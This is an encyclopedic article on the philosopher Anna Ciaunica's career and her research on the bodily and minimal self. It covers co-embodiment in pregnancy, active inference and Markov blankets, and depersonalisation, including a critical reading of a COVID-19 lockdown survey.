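# Anna Ciaunica: philosopher of the bodily self at Lisbon and UCL

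## Training in philosophy and the posts in Fribourg, Porto, Lisbon and London

Anna Ciaunica is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who studies how people come to experience themselves as selves. She works at the Centre for Philosophy of Science of the University of Lisbon (CFCUL) and the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience at University College London (UCL). Her subjects include pregnancy, the immune system, a psychiatric condition in which people feel detached from their own bodies, and interactions with robots and virtual characters. The question "what is self-consciousness?" connects them. It appears in a biography for her conference talk *I Overthink, therefore I'm not*, along with the practical question of how to implement self-consciousness in artificial agents.

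Her answer starts from the body. The bodily self is the sense of being a self that rests on sensing, regulating and moving one's own body. The minimal self is the basic, unreflective sense that an experience is mine, before any story about who I am. Someone who stubs a toe feels the pain as their own without having to work out whose it is. In 2000, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, now one of Ciaunica's collaborators, distinguished this minimal self from the narrative self, which consists of memories, plans and a life story. As Hafner, Hommel and colleagues (2022) remark in *The Mechanisms Underlying the Human Minimal Self*, researchers often take the self as a given and know rather little about how it works or where it comes from. Ciaunica treats the minimal self as bodily from the start. This is a substantive claim, because one could also hold that every experience has an owner, whatever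 kind of body supports it.

### A thesis on the mind-body problem

Ciaunica took her doctorate at the University of Burgundy in Dijon, France. Her thesis, which CFCUL's *Anna Ciaunica* lists as "Physicalism and Qualia", dealt with the mind-body problem, the question of how thoughts, feelings and sensations relate to the brain and the rest of the body. Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical, so that a headache is nothing more than a physical process in the body. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the sting of a nettle, and physicalists find them the hardest part of mental life to account for.

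In an article on Thomas Nagel's philosophy of mind, Waymel uses the distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995 between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness is having information available for report, reasoning and action. A physicalist can explain fairly easily how a brain makes information available, but it is much less clear why any of this should feel like something.

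The "knowledge argument" is one way to turn that puzzle into an argument against physicalism. Dewalque, in a lecture at the University of Liège, counts it among the most discussed of its kind. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gave it its best-known form in 1982. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so there must be a fact that is not physical, and physicalism is false. Physicalists usually deny that Mary learns a new fact. Some reply that she gains only the ability to recognise and imagine red, and others that she comes to think of a fact she already knew under a new concept.

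Ciaunica later objected to the habit of choosing examples like Mary, an adult whose discovery is visual. In *Back to square one*, Ciaunica, Safron and Delafield-Butt complain that debates about consciousness tacitly take the perspective of adults and of vision. They want to begin with early life, and with the link between an experience and the subject who has it. This replaces the question of whether experience is physical with the question of what sort of living body has experiences, which biologists and psychologists can help answer. It does not refute the knowledge argument, which would work as well with a smell or a touch.

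### From Fribourg to London

After Dijon, Ciaunica was a postdoctoral researcher in the philosophy department of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, then a research associate in UCL's Department of Clinical, Educational and Health Psychology, before she took up her present positions. This sequence comes from *Anna Ciaunica (PI)*, on the website of INTERSELF, one of her research projects, which gives no years and leaves out Porto. CFCUL mentions first postdoctoral posts in "Switzerland and Portugal", and the Portuguese one was presumably at the University of Porto. The journal publisher Frontiers lists her under Porto as an editor of *(Dis)Embodied Perception of the Self and Other*, a collection of articles from science and the arts. The affiliations in *Zoomed out*, by Ciaunica, McEllin and colleagues (2022), include Porto's Institute of Philosophy alongside the Lisbon centre and the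 UCL institute, so the three overlapped for a time, at least formally.

During these first posts Ciaunica worked on autism, Möbius syndrome and depersonalisation. Such cases drew her, a metaphysician, towards experiments because they can be used to test theories. Möbius syndrome, for example, is a rare facial paralysis, present from birth, that prevents people from mimicking the expressions of others. Some theories hold that people understand one another's emotions by coupling their bodies, for example by faintly copying a smile. If mimicry is the foundation of this understanding, people with the syndrome should have serious difficulty understanding others' emotions. Findings on how they recognise emotions in faces had cast doubt on that idea.

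Ciaunica, Leonhard Schilbach and Ophelia Deroy defended the theory by arguing that the face is only one channel. People with Möbius syndrome may still combine signals from several senses normally, and may use touch, voice or posture to establish the bodily coupling that their faces do not allow. They contrasted this with autism, in which people can move their faces but often still find social understanding difficult. The defence is reasonable, but if any spared sense can stand in for the face, it becomes hard to say what finding would count against the theory. Solving this problem requires specifying which channels matter and then measuring them in a laboratory.

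Depersonalisation, a distressing feeling of detachment from one's self or body, also suggests that the sense of self varies from person to person, though philosophers had tended to treat it as a fixed feature of experience. People with the condition still perceive and reason, but report that their experiences do not feel like their own, or that they watch themselves from outside. In *When the window cracks* (2020), Ciaunica and Charlton, with Harry Farmer, compared first-hand reports of this detachment with similar reports from Buddhist-derived meditation. They suggested that the ordinary sense of self is like a clean window, which people notice only when it cracks.

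The publications that Ciaunica and colleagues cite in 2022 show roughly when Ciaunica's method changed. Two pieces from 2017, on touch and on the "meeting of bodies", are theoretical. The Möbius argument followed in 2018 and interpreted data that other people had collected. By 2020 Ciaunica had co-authored an experiment on depersonalisation and touch, and *Zoomed out* is an online survey of 622 people during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Ciaunica continued to do philosophy throughout this period.

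### The Lisbon laboratory, the arts network and the book

Biographies differ on Ciaunica's host in Lisbon. CFCUL lists her as a full member with a doctorate and as a member of its scientific council. The biography for the conference talk instead names Instituto Superior Técnico, the university's engineering school. The social-media profile of her laboratory, CELab, names both that school and INESC-ID, a computing research institute. The centre and the engineering school both belong to the University of Lisbon, so the two versions are compatible, but none of the biographies explains the connection. The latest dated records favour the centre. NetIAS's *Anna Ciaunica*, an entry from a network of institutes for advanced study, places her in 2025–2026 at CFCUL and in the Social Neuroscience Group of the UCL institute, with a fellowship in the Netherlands that academic year. The programme for her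 May 2026 talk, *(Dis)Embodied Joint Agency in Human-Artificial Agents Interactions*, gives only the University of Lisbon.

CELab is short for Co-Embodied Self Lab. "Co-embodiment" is Ciaunica's term for the development of one human body inside another. According to MIND Foundation's *Anna Ciaunica, Ph.D*, the lab combines theoretical and experimental work, using methods from phenomenology (the philosophical study of lived experience), experimental psychology and computational neuroscience. Its experiments use virtual reality, recordings of bodily signals such as heartbeats, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to track changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Participants can move far more freely than in a scanner, which matters in experiments where two people, or a person and a robot, interact. Altea Vanni, a research assistant at the lab with a master's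 degree from Turin, studies the sense of shared agency between people and avatars.

Ciaunica also coordinates NECTArs, the Network for Embodied Consciousness and the Arts (INTERSELF's version of the name adds "Technology"). The network brings together artists, researchers, policy makers and people who have experienced the conditions under study. It focuses on self-awareness and the loss of bodily feeling in what it calls a "hyper-digitalized world". She is an associate editor of the journal *Philosophical Psychology*.

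Ciaunica has been preparing a book for some time, which INTERSELF announced as *From Cells to Selves: the Co-Embodied Roots of Human Self-Consciousness*. It does not yet seem to be out, but an essay that shares the first half of its title, *From cells to selves*, appeared in the online magazine Aeon in 2025. According to the essay's subtitle, contemplating the world requires a body, and a body requires an immune system.

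### The collaborators and the theory they share

Much of Ciaunica's work takes its theoretical framework from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at UCL's Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging and a co-author of several of her papers. The framework is mathematical, but it starts from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions within limits it can survive. Human body temperature, for instance, has to stay close to 37°C. A body that responded only once it was dangerously cold would often respond too late, so good regulation depends on prediction.

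A prior is an expectation held before new sensory evidence arrives. How far the evidence should shift it depends on precision, the confidence given to an expectation or a signal, which statisticians define as the inverse of its variance. Suppose the prior for one's heart rate is 60 beats a minute and the signal from the chest indicates 80. If the prior is four times as precise as the signal, the best combined estimate is (4 × 60 + 1 × 80) / 5, or 64. If the signal is four times as precise as the prior, the estimate is 76, so the same heartbeat can be perceived quite differently. *Embodied Neuropsychodynamics of the Relational Self Across Space and Time* describes this weighting as amplifying or damping signals from the body and the surroundings according to context. Ciaunica's account of depersonalisation centres on how this weighting might go wrong.

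Friston's free energy principle generalises the idea. It is the proposal that living systems persist by keeping the mismatch between expected and actual sensations low. In symbols, the quantity to keep low is

F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]

where s stands for the sensations, x for whatever causes them, and q(x) for the organism's current estimate of those causes. The term −ln p(s) is the "surprise", which is large when the sensations are improbable for an organism of that kind, as the sensation of a body at 30°C is for a human being. D measures how far the current estimate lies from the best one that the sensations permit. It is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. An organism cannot easily calculate surprise, because it would have to take account of every possible cause of what it senses. It can work with F, however, and by lowering F it limits how surprising its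 sensations can be.

Active inference is the theory, built on this principle, that organisms reduce the mismatch both by revising expectations, which brings q(x) closer to the evidence, and by acting, which changes the evidence. The difference matters for homeostasis because a shivering person cannot solve the problem by coming to expect a body temperature of 30°C. The prior has to stay fixed while the person acts, for example by putting on a coat. ("Expect" is a statistical term here, and the person need not be thinking about temperature.) Ciaunica and Safron (2022) call active inference a "process theory", meaning an account of how organisms survive in uncertain surroundings. Such an account is easier to test against evidence than the free energy principle, which on its own predicts little about what any particular brain or body will do.

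According to *The fetus/infant*, a paper on mothers and infants, a complex organism needs a model of itself to tell the sensations its own actions produce from those with an outside source. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who has written with Ciaunica on depersonalisation, starts his account of the self from regulation. *From hidden springs to endless oceans* quotes his view that experiences of having and being a body are "best guesses", which evolution has shaped to keep the organism alive. Movement may be just as important as regulation. In *An Embodied Cognition Perspective on the Role of Interoception*, Musculus, Tünte and colleagues (2021) argue that movement and interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, influence each other and together build the minimal self.

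Two of Ciaunica's other collaborators have worked on infancy. Aikaterini (Katerina) Fotopoulou, a psychologist and neuroscientist at UCL, wrote one of the 2017 pieces on touch with Ciaunica. She and Manos Tsakiris have argued that infants learn to model their own internal states through bodily contact with a caregiver. *An economic model of the drives from Friston's free energy perspective* describes this proposal at some length. Jonathan Delafield-Butt, of the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, studies movement in infancy and in autism.

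Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies how groups of cells coordinate to build and repair bodies. He co-wrote *The brain is not mental!* (2023), which argues that immune cells work with neurons in human cognition.

The emphasis on infancy follows from the theory. A newborn cannot put on a coat or find food, so someone else must do much of what keeps its body within safe limits. A fetus is even more dependent, and Ciaunica has come to look for the beginnings of the minimal self before birth.

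## How the self begins inside another body

Ciaunica's account of where the self comes from began with newborns and their caregivers, and moved back into the womb a few years later. The starting question was whether the minimal self is part of experience from the outset or something that other people help to produce. In *The touched self*, Ciaunica and Fotopoulou (2017) attributed the first view to the philosophers Gallagher, Dorothée Legrand and Dan Zahavi, who hold that any experience has a minimal self built into it. They attributed the second to authors such as the psychologists Peter Fonagy and Wolfgang Prinz, who think that children acquire a self through social exchange.

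### Touch and the dispute over the minimal self

Ciaunica and Fotopoulou objected that both sides tacitly imagine social life as one person looking at another from a distance. Newborns do little of this. Their social contact is mostly being fed, held and stroked. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou therefore built on research into interoception and into affective touch, the slow, gentle stroking that most people find pleasant.

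A newborn receives signals from its skin, muscles and internal organs, and must sort them into distinct perceptions. Patterns that occur in several senses at once help it do this. When a parent rocks a baby and sings in time, for example, the baby feels and hears the same rhythm. Older children can find such patterns by moving about and handling things, but a newborn has too little control over its limbs to do this, so the patterns have to come from close bodily contact. Ciaunica and Fotopoulou conclude that the minimal self is "by necessity co-constituted by other bodies".

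Zahavi, a Danish philosopher in the phenomenological tradition, means something thinner by the minimal self. When someone tastes coffee, the taste is present to that person in a way it is not present to anyone else. Zahavi treats this first-person character as a feature of experience itself, so a creature that had never met another would still have it. He defended this narrower definition in *Thin, Thinner, Thinnest*, a short chapter in the same 2017 volume as *The touched self*. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, a cross-disciplinary dialogue, also mentions an intermediate position, that the minimal self and socially formed experience are equally basic.

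The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zahavi's thesis concerns what it is for an experience to be someone's, while the research on touch concerns how infants develop. A newborn in an incubator who feels hungry before anyone has stroked it presumably feels its own hunger. Infants also need oxygen to have experiences, but nobody concludes that oxygen is part of the self. To contradict Zahavi, Ciaunica and Fotopoulou would have to show that without contact no experience would belong to anyone, and findings about pleasant stroking cannot show this. But the bodily self involves more than ownership of experience, and the findings can support the claim that how a child senses and regulates its body may depend on how others have handled it. Later authors do not always distinguish the two claims. *Development of interoception*, a 2026 review of maternal touch, gives the caregiver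 a "constitutive role" in the bodily self, but concludes only that the development of interoception "may be inherently relational".

### The first prior

Moving the argument into the womb answers the incubator example, because everyone was inside another body before they had any experience. Ciaunica did this in *The First Prior* (2021), written with Axel Constant, Fotopoulou and Hubert Preissl, who records fetal brain activity.

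The argument starts from the role of priors in perception. People owe many of their priors to earlier perceptions, which depended in turn on still earlier priors. Following the chain back leads to the first sensations an organism has, and these occur before birth. An account of perception that begins with adults, or even with newborns, leaves out the part of the chain on which the rest depends. (Evolution supplies some expectations too, so the chain does not have to start from nothing.)

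At that stage the organism lives inside another one, a condition called co-embodiment. In *What is it like to be in early sensory life?*, Ciaunica (2023) stresses that everyone has grown inside someone else's body, though not everyone will carry a child. Co-embodiment involves co-homeostasis, the joint regulation of bodily conditions by two organisms. Blood in the umbilical cord carries oxygen and nutrients to the fetus, and the mother's body shields it from changes in temperature. The placenta, which grows largely from the embryo's cells, releases hormones that alter the mother's metabolism. If the minimal self grows out of the regulation of a body, as Ciaunica thinks, then it begins in a process that two organisms share.

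It is less clear why these first expectations should still matter decades later. In the simplest model of learning, each new observation reduces the weight of the starting prior. If the prior and every observation have the same precision, the prior's share of the estimate after n observations is 1/(1 + n), or 1 per cent after 99 observations. A more precise prior also loses weight, but more slowly. Expectations from the womb could therefore have little influence by adulthood, unless something in development fixes them.

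### Floating and the handover at birth

Wilkinson (2025), in *What is Balance?*, describes one way in which this could happen. Nicholas Wilkinson is an independent researcher who has taken up Ciaunica's idea of co-homeostasis, and Wilkinson first posted the paper in October 2023 under the title *Hanging in there*. It deals with a puzzle about balance. A newborn gnu starts working to stand within minutes of birth, whereas robots that learn to balance from scratch begin by flailing at random. Wilkinson's explanation is that the animal is trying to restore a condition in which it has already lived. A fetus floats in fluid of nearly its own density, which holds up every part of its body in any position. The paper expresses the lack of such support as

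B = 1 − ρ(medium) / ρ(body)

where ρ is density and B is the share of the body's weight that the surrounding medium does not carry. Human fetuses of more than 3 kg have a mean density of about 1.021 g/cm³, so in a fluid as dense as water B is about 0.02. In air it is almost 1. After birth the muscles have to make up for the missing support. Wilkinson regards balance as this work, a form of regulation comparable to keeping warm, and calls the change a "co-homeostatic handover": the mother's body first maintains a condition for the child, which then has to maintain it alone.

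Wilkinson's account adds to *The First Prior* a reason why early settings might last. According to Wilkinson, spinal cord circuits that produce rhythmic movement form while the fetus is afloat, and some of their settings then become permanent. Because these settings do not adjust to the new load after birth, the load registers as an error that the newborn works to reduce.

The evidence for this is still thin. In one experiment, altering the buoyancy of chick embryos changed how their movements developed. In a computer simulation of a human fetus, removing the fluid and laying the body on a flat surface disrupted the body map that the simulated brain learned. However, a human fetus does not float freely throughout pregnancy. *Impact of maternal posture on fetal physiology in human pregnancy* puts the end of near-weightlessness at about 21 to 22 weeks. After 26 weeks, with less fluid around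 it, the fetus bears about 60 to 80 per cent of its weight. So the settings would have to be fixed by about the middle of pregnancy, and much of the handover would happen before birth.

The chick embryo also raises a difficulty for Ciaunica, because it floats in amniotic fluid inside an egg, with no other animal's body around it. If buoyancy sets the norm, the fluid matters, and a mother's body is only one way of providing it.

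### Fetal movement and touch

Whatever fixes early expectations, a fetus must first be able to form them. Ciaunica and colleagues had already compared theories of consciousness with evidence of fetal anticipation in *Back to square one*. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024), in *Sensorimotor foundations of self-consciousness in utero*, review the evidence again and argue that purposeful movement does not develop out of automatic reflexes. Their main findings, by gestational age, are these:

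| Age | Observation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks, 2 days | Small sideways bends of the head or rump | High-resolution transvaginal ultrasound |
| 8 weeks | Movements of the trunk, head and limbs | Ultrasound |
| 14–22 weeks | The hand moves more slowly towards the eye than towards the mouth | Ultrasound recordings of arm speed |
| From 19 weeks | The mouth opens while the hand is still on its way there | 4D ultrasound (moving three-dimensional images) |
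| 33 weeks | The brain responds to an unexpected change of tone | Magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields |
| 35 weeks | The brain responds when a sequence of tones breaks its pattern | Magnetoencephalography |

The arm-speed study is especially informative because a hand that slows before it reaches the eye cannot be reacting to the touch. Umberto Castiello and colleagues found something similar when they observed five pairs of twins at 14 and 18 weeks. The fetuses moved differently depending on whether they reached for themselves, their surroundings or the other twin. Five pairs is a small sample, and the geometry of a crowded womb may account for part of the difference.

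Fetuses also touch their foreheads around the edge of the area that nerves have reached. As the nerves grow, this edge moves and the touching moves with it, which suggests that the change in sensation, rather than a particular spot on the head, attracts the hand. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica interpret this as testing the boundary between self and other. But a simple tendency to return to places where sensation changes would produce the same pattern.

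They also report that fetuses moved less when their mother touched her abdomen, but not when another adult touched it. This is perhaps the finding closest to the 2017 argument about touch, but it is hard to interpret. A mother who reaches for her abdomen also tenses muscles and shifts her posture, and the fetus may be responding to that.

### From control to experience

None of this yet shows that a fetus feels anything. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica describe fetuses at 18 weeks as "acting with knowledge" and treat anticipation as a form of awareness. But adults tense their legs and trunk before they raise an arm, usually without noticing, so the body can prepare for the effects of a movement without any experience of doing so. Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica acknowledge this gap and call for empirical work on the link between early perception and subjective experience.

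*Can We Talk About Fetal Consciousness?* includes an ultrasound study that compared fetuses exposed to the sound "ma" with fetuses that were not. At 32 and 36 weeks, the exposed fetuses stretched their mouths more often, as one does to make that sound, but did not pucker their lips more often. This specific effect on movement is evidence of learning, but it does not establish that the fetuses consciously heard the sound.

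Brain development makes the early movements even harder to interpret. According to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a deep brain structure that relays sensory signals, form at around week 25. Many researchers regard these connections as a basis for consciousness, but the hand movements appear weeks before they form. Anyone who takes the movements as signs of experience must therefore hold that structures below the cortex are enough for it, and Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica assign a critical role to the brainstem. Other researchers reach a similar position from different evidence in *When does consciousness arise?*, a 2026 paper that traces consciousness to feelings such as hunger and pain, which depend on the upper brainstem.

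*The forgotten body*, a 2024 letter in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, criticises the philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues for tacitly assuming that activity in the cortex is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. It calls the question of when consciousness begins the "easy" problem, and reserves "hard" for the question of how experience gets started at all.

The easy problem is still unsolved. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026), 13 per cent of the researchers who responded placed the beginning of consciousness early in pregnancy, 44 per cent later in pregnancy, and 10 per cent at birth. A majority therefore accept some experience before birth, and the later date that most of them chose probably fits the experiments with tones better than those with hands.

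Ciaunica responds that an "experiential continuum" connects early and later life regardless of when consciousness first emerges. This seems too strong. If a fetus feels nothing at 20 weeks, only regulation and learning continue from that age into later life, and experience begins later. There would still be reason to study fetuses, since learning without consciousness could shape later experience, but the reason would be to understand what causes the minimal self, not its first appearance.

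### Two immune systems and a shared boundary

*Nested selves* (2024), which Ciaunica wrote with Levin, Friston, Fernando Rosas and others, approaches pregnancy through the immune system. A fetus carries genes from its father that are foreign to the mother, yet her immune system normally tolerates it. Ciaunica and her colleagues describe two immune systems that "negotiate" the exchange of resources and information so that both organisms can keep regulating themselves. "Negotiate" is a metaphor for two-way chemical signalling. They also point out that interactions between cells in the early embryo determine how many individuals it will form, as twins illustrate. Development thus produces separate individuals rather than starting with them.

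To describe how the two organisms relate, the paper uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is the set of states that makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside for anyone who knows those states. In symbols,

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

where μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket. Suppose that someone's skin is cold on 80 per cent of winter days and 20 per cent of summer days. Suppose also that a temperature-regulating region of the brain is active 90 per cent of the time when the skin is cold, and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The season is then a fair guide to the brain: the region is active with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 in winter, and 0.26 in summer. But if one already knows that the skin is cold, the probability is 0.9 in either season. Knowing the season adds nothing, so the state of the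 skin is a blanket between the brain and the weather.

In active inference, a Markov blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. When two organisms share a blanket, each is part of the other's outside and senses what the other does. In pregnancy, the natural candidates for this shared blanket are the placenta, the membranes and the wall of the uterus. Mother and fetus together also have a blanket between them and the rest of the world, so the blankets are nested. Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) simulated how blankets can emerge at several scales in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, so nesting is at least mathematically possible. *The fetus/infant* extends the idea past birth, treating mother and child as two coupled models that develop together.

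The placenta may not satisfy the formula. Antibodies that crossed from the mother weeks ago still circulate in the fetus, so the two immune systems may remain correlated even given the placenta's complete current state. A modeller can fix this by adding past states to the blanket or by leaving antibodies out of the model.

Such choices matter because the mathematics provides only statistical tools within a model, and claiming a real boundary between a system and its surroundings takes a further philosophical argument. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues drew this distinction in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), calling the tools "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposedly real boundaries "Friston blankets".

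A shared blanket is a useful statistical tool for organising hypotheses about what passes between mother and fetus. It cannot show how many selves are present, because the modeller has to assign variables to the mother and to the fetus before looking for a blanket between them. Some philosophers and biologists dispute that assignment. Oxford University Press' *The Placenta and the Integration of Mother and Fetus* summarises work by Elselijn Kingma and others who deny that mother and fetus have separate immune systems or physiologies. They regard the pregnant mammal as a temporary form in the life cycle, a "gravida". Someone with this view could use the same equations while denying that they describe two nested selves.

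In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston answer the general charge of confusing a model with reality. They argue that the free energy principle is openly a model, which treats physical systems as if they were modelling their surroundings, and that using it this way involves no confusion. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use blankets to settle where one self ends and another begins.

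According to *Body as First Teacher*, most active-inference accounts rely on "weak, potentially trivial conceptions of embodiment". The formula for a blanket illustrates this worry, since it applies equally to a cell, a person or a thermostat. Co-homeostasis is not trivial in this sense, because it depends on particular facts about placentas, blood and temperature. But these facts come from physiology and can be stated without mentioning blankets or free energy.

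*Body as First Teacher* also proposes a stronger kind of embodiment, in which the rhythms of the developing organs, especially the heartbeat, help to form the brain's cognitive architecture before birth. This is mainly the fetus's own heartbeat, but Ciaunica puts more weight on the mother's, which the fetus hears continuously. Infants born very early lose the mother's heartbeat and keep their own. Comparing them with infants born at term might help to show whether the mother's body makes a difference, if researchers could separate this loss from the many other effects of premature birth.

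## Depersonalisation: the theory, a lockdown survey and the walking projects

If the sense of self comes from the way a body senses and regulates itself, it should change when that process goes wrong. Ciaunica's main example is the detachment people feel in depersonalisation. Some feel they are facing a stranger when they look in the mirror. In *I overthink—Therefore I am not*, Ciaunica, Seth and colleagues (2022) quote one person who says, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control". The detachment can extend to emotions, which seem flat, and to memories and plans, which no longer form a life story. In *Embodied consciousness and its disorders* (2024), a set of workshop abstracts from the University of Lisbon, adult life is compared to "a hazy fever dream" by Joe Perkins, a trustee of the British charity Unreal who has had the condition for over 16 years.

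The chronic form, depersonalisation disorder, affects about 1 to 2 per cent of people and usually begins before the age of 25. According to Ciaunica and colleagues, almost half of college students report having had a passing episode, and tiredness, lack of sleep or travel to a new place can cause one.

### The transparent self

Ciaunica's explanation starts from sensations that people normally ignore. In *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*, Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021) develop the earlier comparison with a clean window, calling the ordinary sense of self "transparent" because people perceive the world through their bodies but seldom notice their bodies. Something counts as transparent only if the person could notice it. Someone may turn towards a restaurant before realising that they are hungry, and can then attend to the hunger. The firing of their neurons is unconscious rather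 than transparent, because they cannot attend to it.

Touch is the main example. People wear clothes for most of their lives but rarely feel them, which is why Ciaunica and her co-authors call clothes a "second skin". A person who touches a table feels both the table and their own hand, so background touch might connect people with their surroundings as well as mark where their bodies end. If it is what makes people feel present, losing it would make both self and world seem remote, and sufferers often describe a pane of glass between themselves and everything else.

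The clothes example shows that people ignore constant touch, but not that their sense of presence depends on it. People also stop hearing a refrigerator's hum, and nobody thinks the hum helps sustain their sense of self. *I overthink* offers a more specific mechanism, involving the sensations people produce by moving.

### Turning down one's own signals

In somatosensory attenuation, the brain turns down the touch and movement signals that a person's own actions produce. People usually cannot tickle themselves because the brain predicts the touch and damps its response. Someone running to catch a ball likewise relies on signals from their legs without noticing them, and so can concentrate on the ball.

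In active inference, attending to a signal means raising its precision, and attenuating it means lowering that precision. The same weighting affects how people perceive their heartbeat. Suppose 0 stands for a leg that moves exactly as a runner expects, and a signal of 10 indicates a large deviation. If the prior has a precision of 4 and the signal a precision of 1, the estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 2, and the runner hardly notices the leg. If the precisions are swapped, the estimate is (1 × 0 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 8, and the leg's movement draws the runner's attention, although the signal has not changed.

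Attenuation also allows movements to start. Before an arm moves, the senses correctly indicate that it is still, which contradicts the brain's expectation that it is moving. The arm moves only if the brain briefly gives this evidence little weight.

### Actor and observer

Ciaunica and colleagues propose that attenuation fails in depersonalisation because prolonged or extreme uncertainty disrupts it. Someone opening a champagne bottle for the first time sensibly watches their own hands. After a car crash, a frightening drug experience or months of stress, the brain may treat every action as if it were similarly new and dangerous. The extra vigilance then undermines the feeling of control, which depends on being able to ignore one's own movements.

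A runner who monitors every stride can start to feel like a spectator of someone else's run. Sensations that normally stay in the background now seem to come from outside, and the person has two competing explanations, either that they control what they perceive and do or that they only perceive it. They feel split into an actor and an observer. Ciaunica and her co-authors suggest that uncertainty about "the sort of self that I am" may itself cause some of the distress.

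On this account, people with depersonalisation still have selves but cannot stop monitoring them. This fits how many of them behave, constantly checking how they feel and brooding on whether they or the world are real. Someone without a self could also hardly be troubled by its absence. But the checking might also be a result of the condition, since anyone who suddenly felt unreal would have good reason to check. To settle this, researchers would have to follow people over time and see whether the monitoring or the detachment comes first.

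Researchers have proposed a similar failure of attenuation in schizophrenia. In a delusion of control, a person believes that somebody else is moving their arm, whereas a person with depersonalisation says only that it feels that way. *I overthink* attributes the difference to a higher-level belief that the action is one's own. People can keep this belief if they lower their confidence in their expectations of how the action should feel. This describes the contrast well, but it means that the higher-level belief, rather than failed attenuation, has to explain why someone develops depersonalisation instead of psychosis. It is unclear why some people keep that belief and others do not.

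The theory also has trouble explaining how people with depersonalisation move. If attenuation is necessary for starting a movement, people whose attenuation fails should be slow or clumsy, yet depersonalisation seems to cause no visible change in behaviour. For the theory to hold, the failure would have to be partial, or affect only the later stages at which people become aware of what they are doing.

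It is also unclear which way the balance tilts. *I overthink* describes it in one place as tilting towards priors about the self and in another towards incoming signals. In the runner example, these are opposite errors, which give estimates of 2 and 8. Both could occur at different levels of the brain, with exaggerated bodily signals at a low level and rigid beliefs about the self at a high one. Showing that this works would require a mathematical model, which the paper leaves for later.

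In earlier work with Keisuke Suzuki and Hugo Critchley, Anil Seth, one of its authors, had argued nearly the opposite, that the signals from inside the body are too imprecise. In *It Is Movement All the Way Down*, Alekseeva and Ciaunica (2025) favour the view that the signals are too precise. They leave open whether the brain fails to turn these signals down or actively turns them up.

### The lockdown survey

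The COVID-19 lockdowns let researchers study the condition outside the laboratory, because they kept people indoors, at screens and away from one another. For *Zoomed out*, Ciaunica and colleagues recruited participants through the online platform Prolific in April and May 2021, and analysed the answers of the 622 who had spent more than a month of the previous six in lockdown. Each completed the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, which measures the frequency and duration of 29 experiences and gives a score from 0 to 290. They also estimated their weekly hours on eight activities during those six months and before the pandemic.

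The table gives the correlations with the depersonalisation score as Kendall's tau, a measure based on rank order. Each p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if no true correlation existed.

| Activity | Time spent during lockdown | Change since before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Computer games | 0.10 (p < 0.001) | 0.138 (p < 0.001) |
| Films, television and videos | 0.026 (p = 0.383) | 0.109 (p < 0.001) |
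| Online meetings | 0.077 (p = 0.008) | 0.054 (p = 0.063) |
| Physical exercise | −0.066 (p = 0.027) | −0.027 (p = 0.354) |
| Manual work | 0.043 (p = 0.150) | 0.022 (p = 0.476) |
| Time away from home | −0.03 (p = 0.3) | −0.019 (p = 0.51) |
| Meeting people outside the home | −0.009 (p = 0.771) | −0.015 (p = 0.606) |
| Meeting people at home | −0.002 (p = 0.947) | 0.023 (p = 0.429) |

These relationships are weak. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.10 means that if two participants were picked at random, the one who played more would also have the higher score 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The analysis also did not correct for multiple comparisons. It includes 17 correlations, counting one with the overall influence of lockdown on a person's life (0.151), so a strict correction would require p to be below about 0.003 (0.05 / 17). The results for gaming, increased viewing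 and the overall influence of lockdown would meet that threshold, but those for online meetings and exercise would not.

The discussion also overstates the result for meetings. It describes increased participation, compared with before lockdown, as "positively correlated" with depersonalisation, but the correlation in the table is 0.054, which is not significant. According to a later passage, only the total time spent in meetings showed an effect.

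The survey found no link with in-person contact, which is awkward for a theory that gives touch such importance. Ciaunica and her co-authors reply that most people were meeting hardly anyone, so there was little variation to detect, and that they had not asked whether the meetings involved touch. Both points are fair, but the survey still provides no evidence for the value of physical closeness.

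A correlational survey cannot show what causes what, as *Zoomed out* acknowledges. Gaming might encourage detachment, detached people might prefer games, or anxiety might lead to both. Even if gaming does cause detachment, Ciaunica and her co-authors' suggestion that games draw attention away from the body fits poorly with *I overthink*. If people with depersonalisation monitor their own signals too closely, a distraction ought to help. Ciaunica would presumably answer that they think about themselves too much and feel their bodies too little. That is plausible, but "self-related" signals then include both thoughts and bodily sensations, and the theory needs to specify which the brain fails to turn down.

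### Dreams

*I overthink* also made testable predictions. People with depersonalisation should feel more in control and less stuck in their heads when they hear their own footsteps. They should feel closer to their former selves while dreaming, when they reflect less on themselves. They should also find gentle stroking less pleasant than other people do, and show reduced attenuation in experiments.

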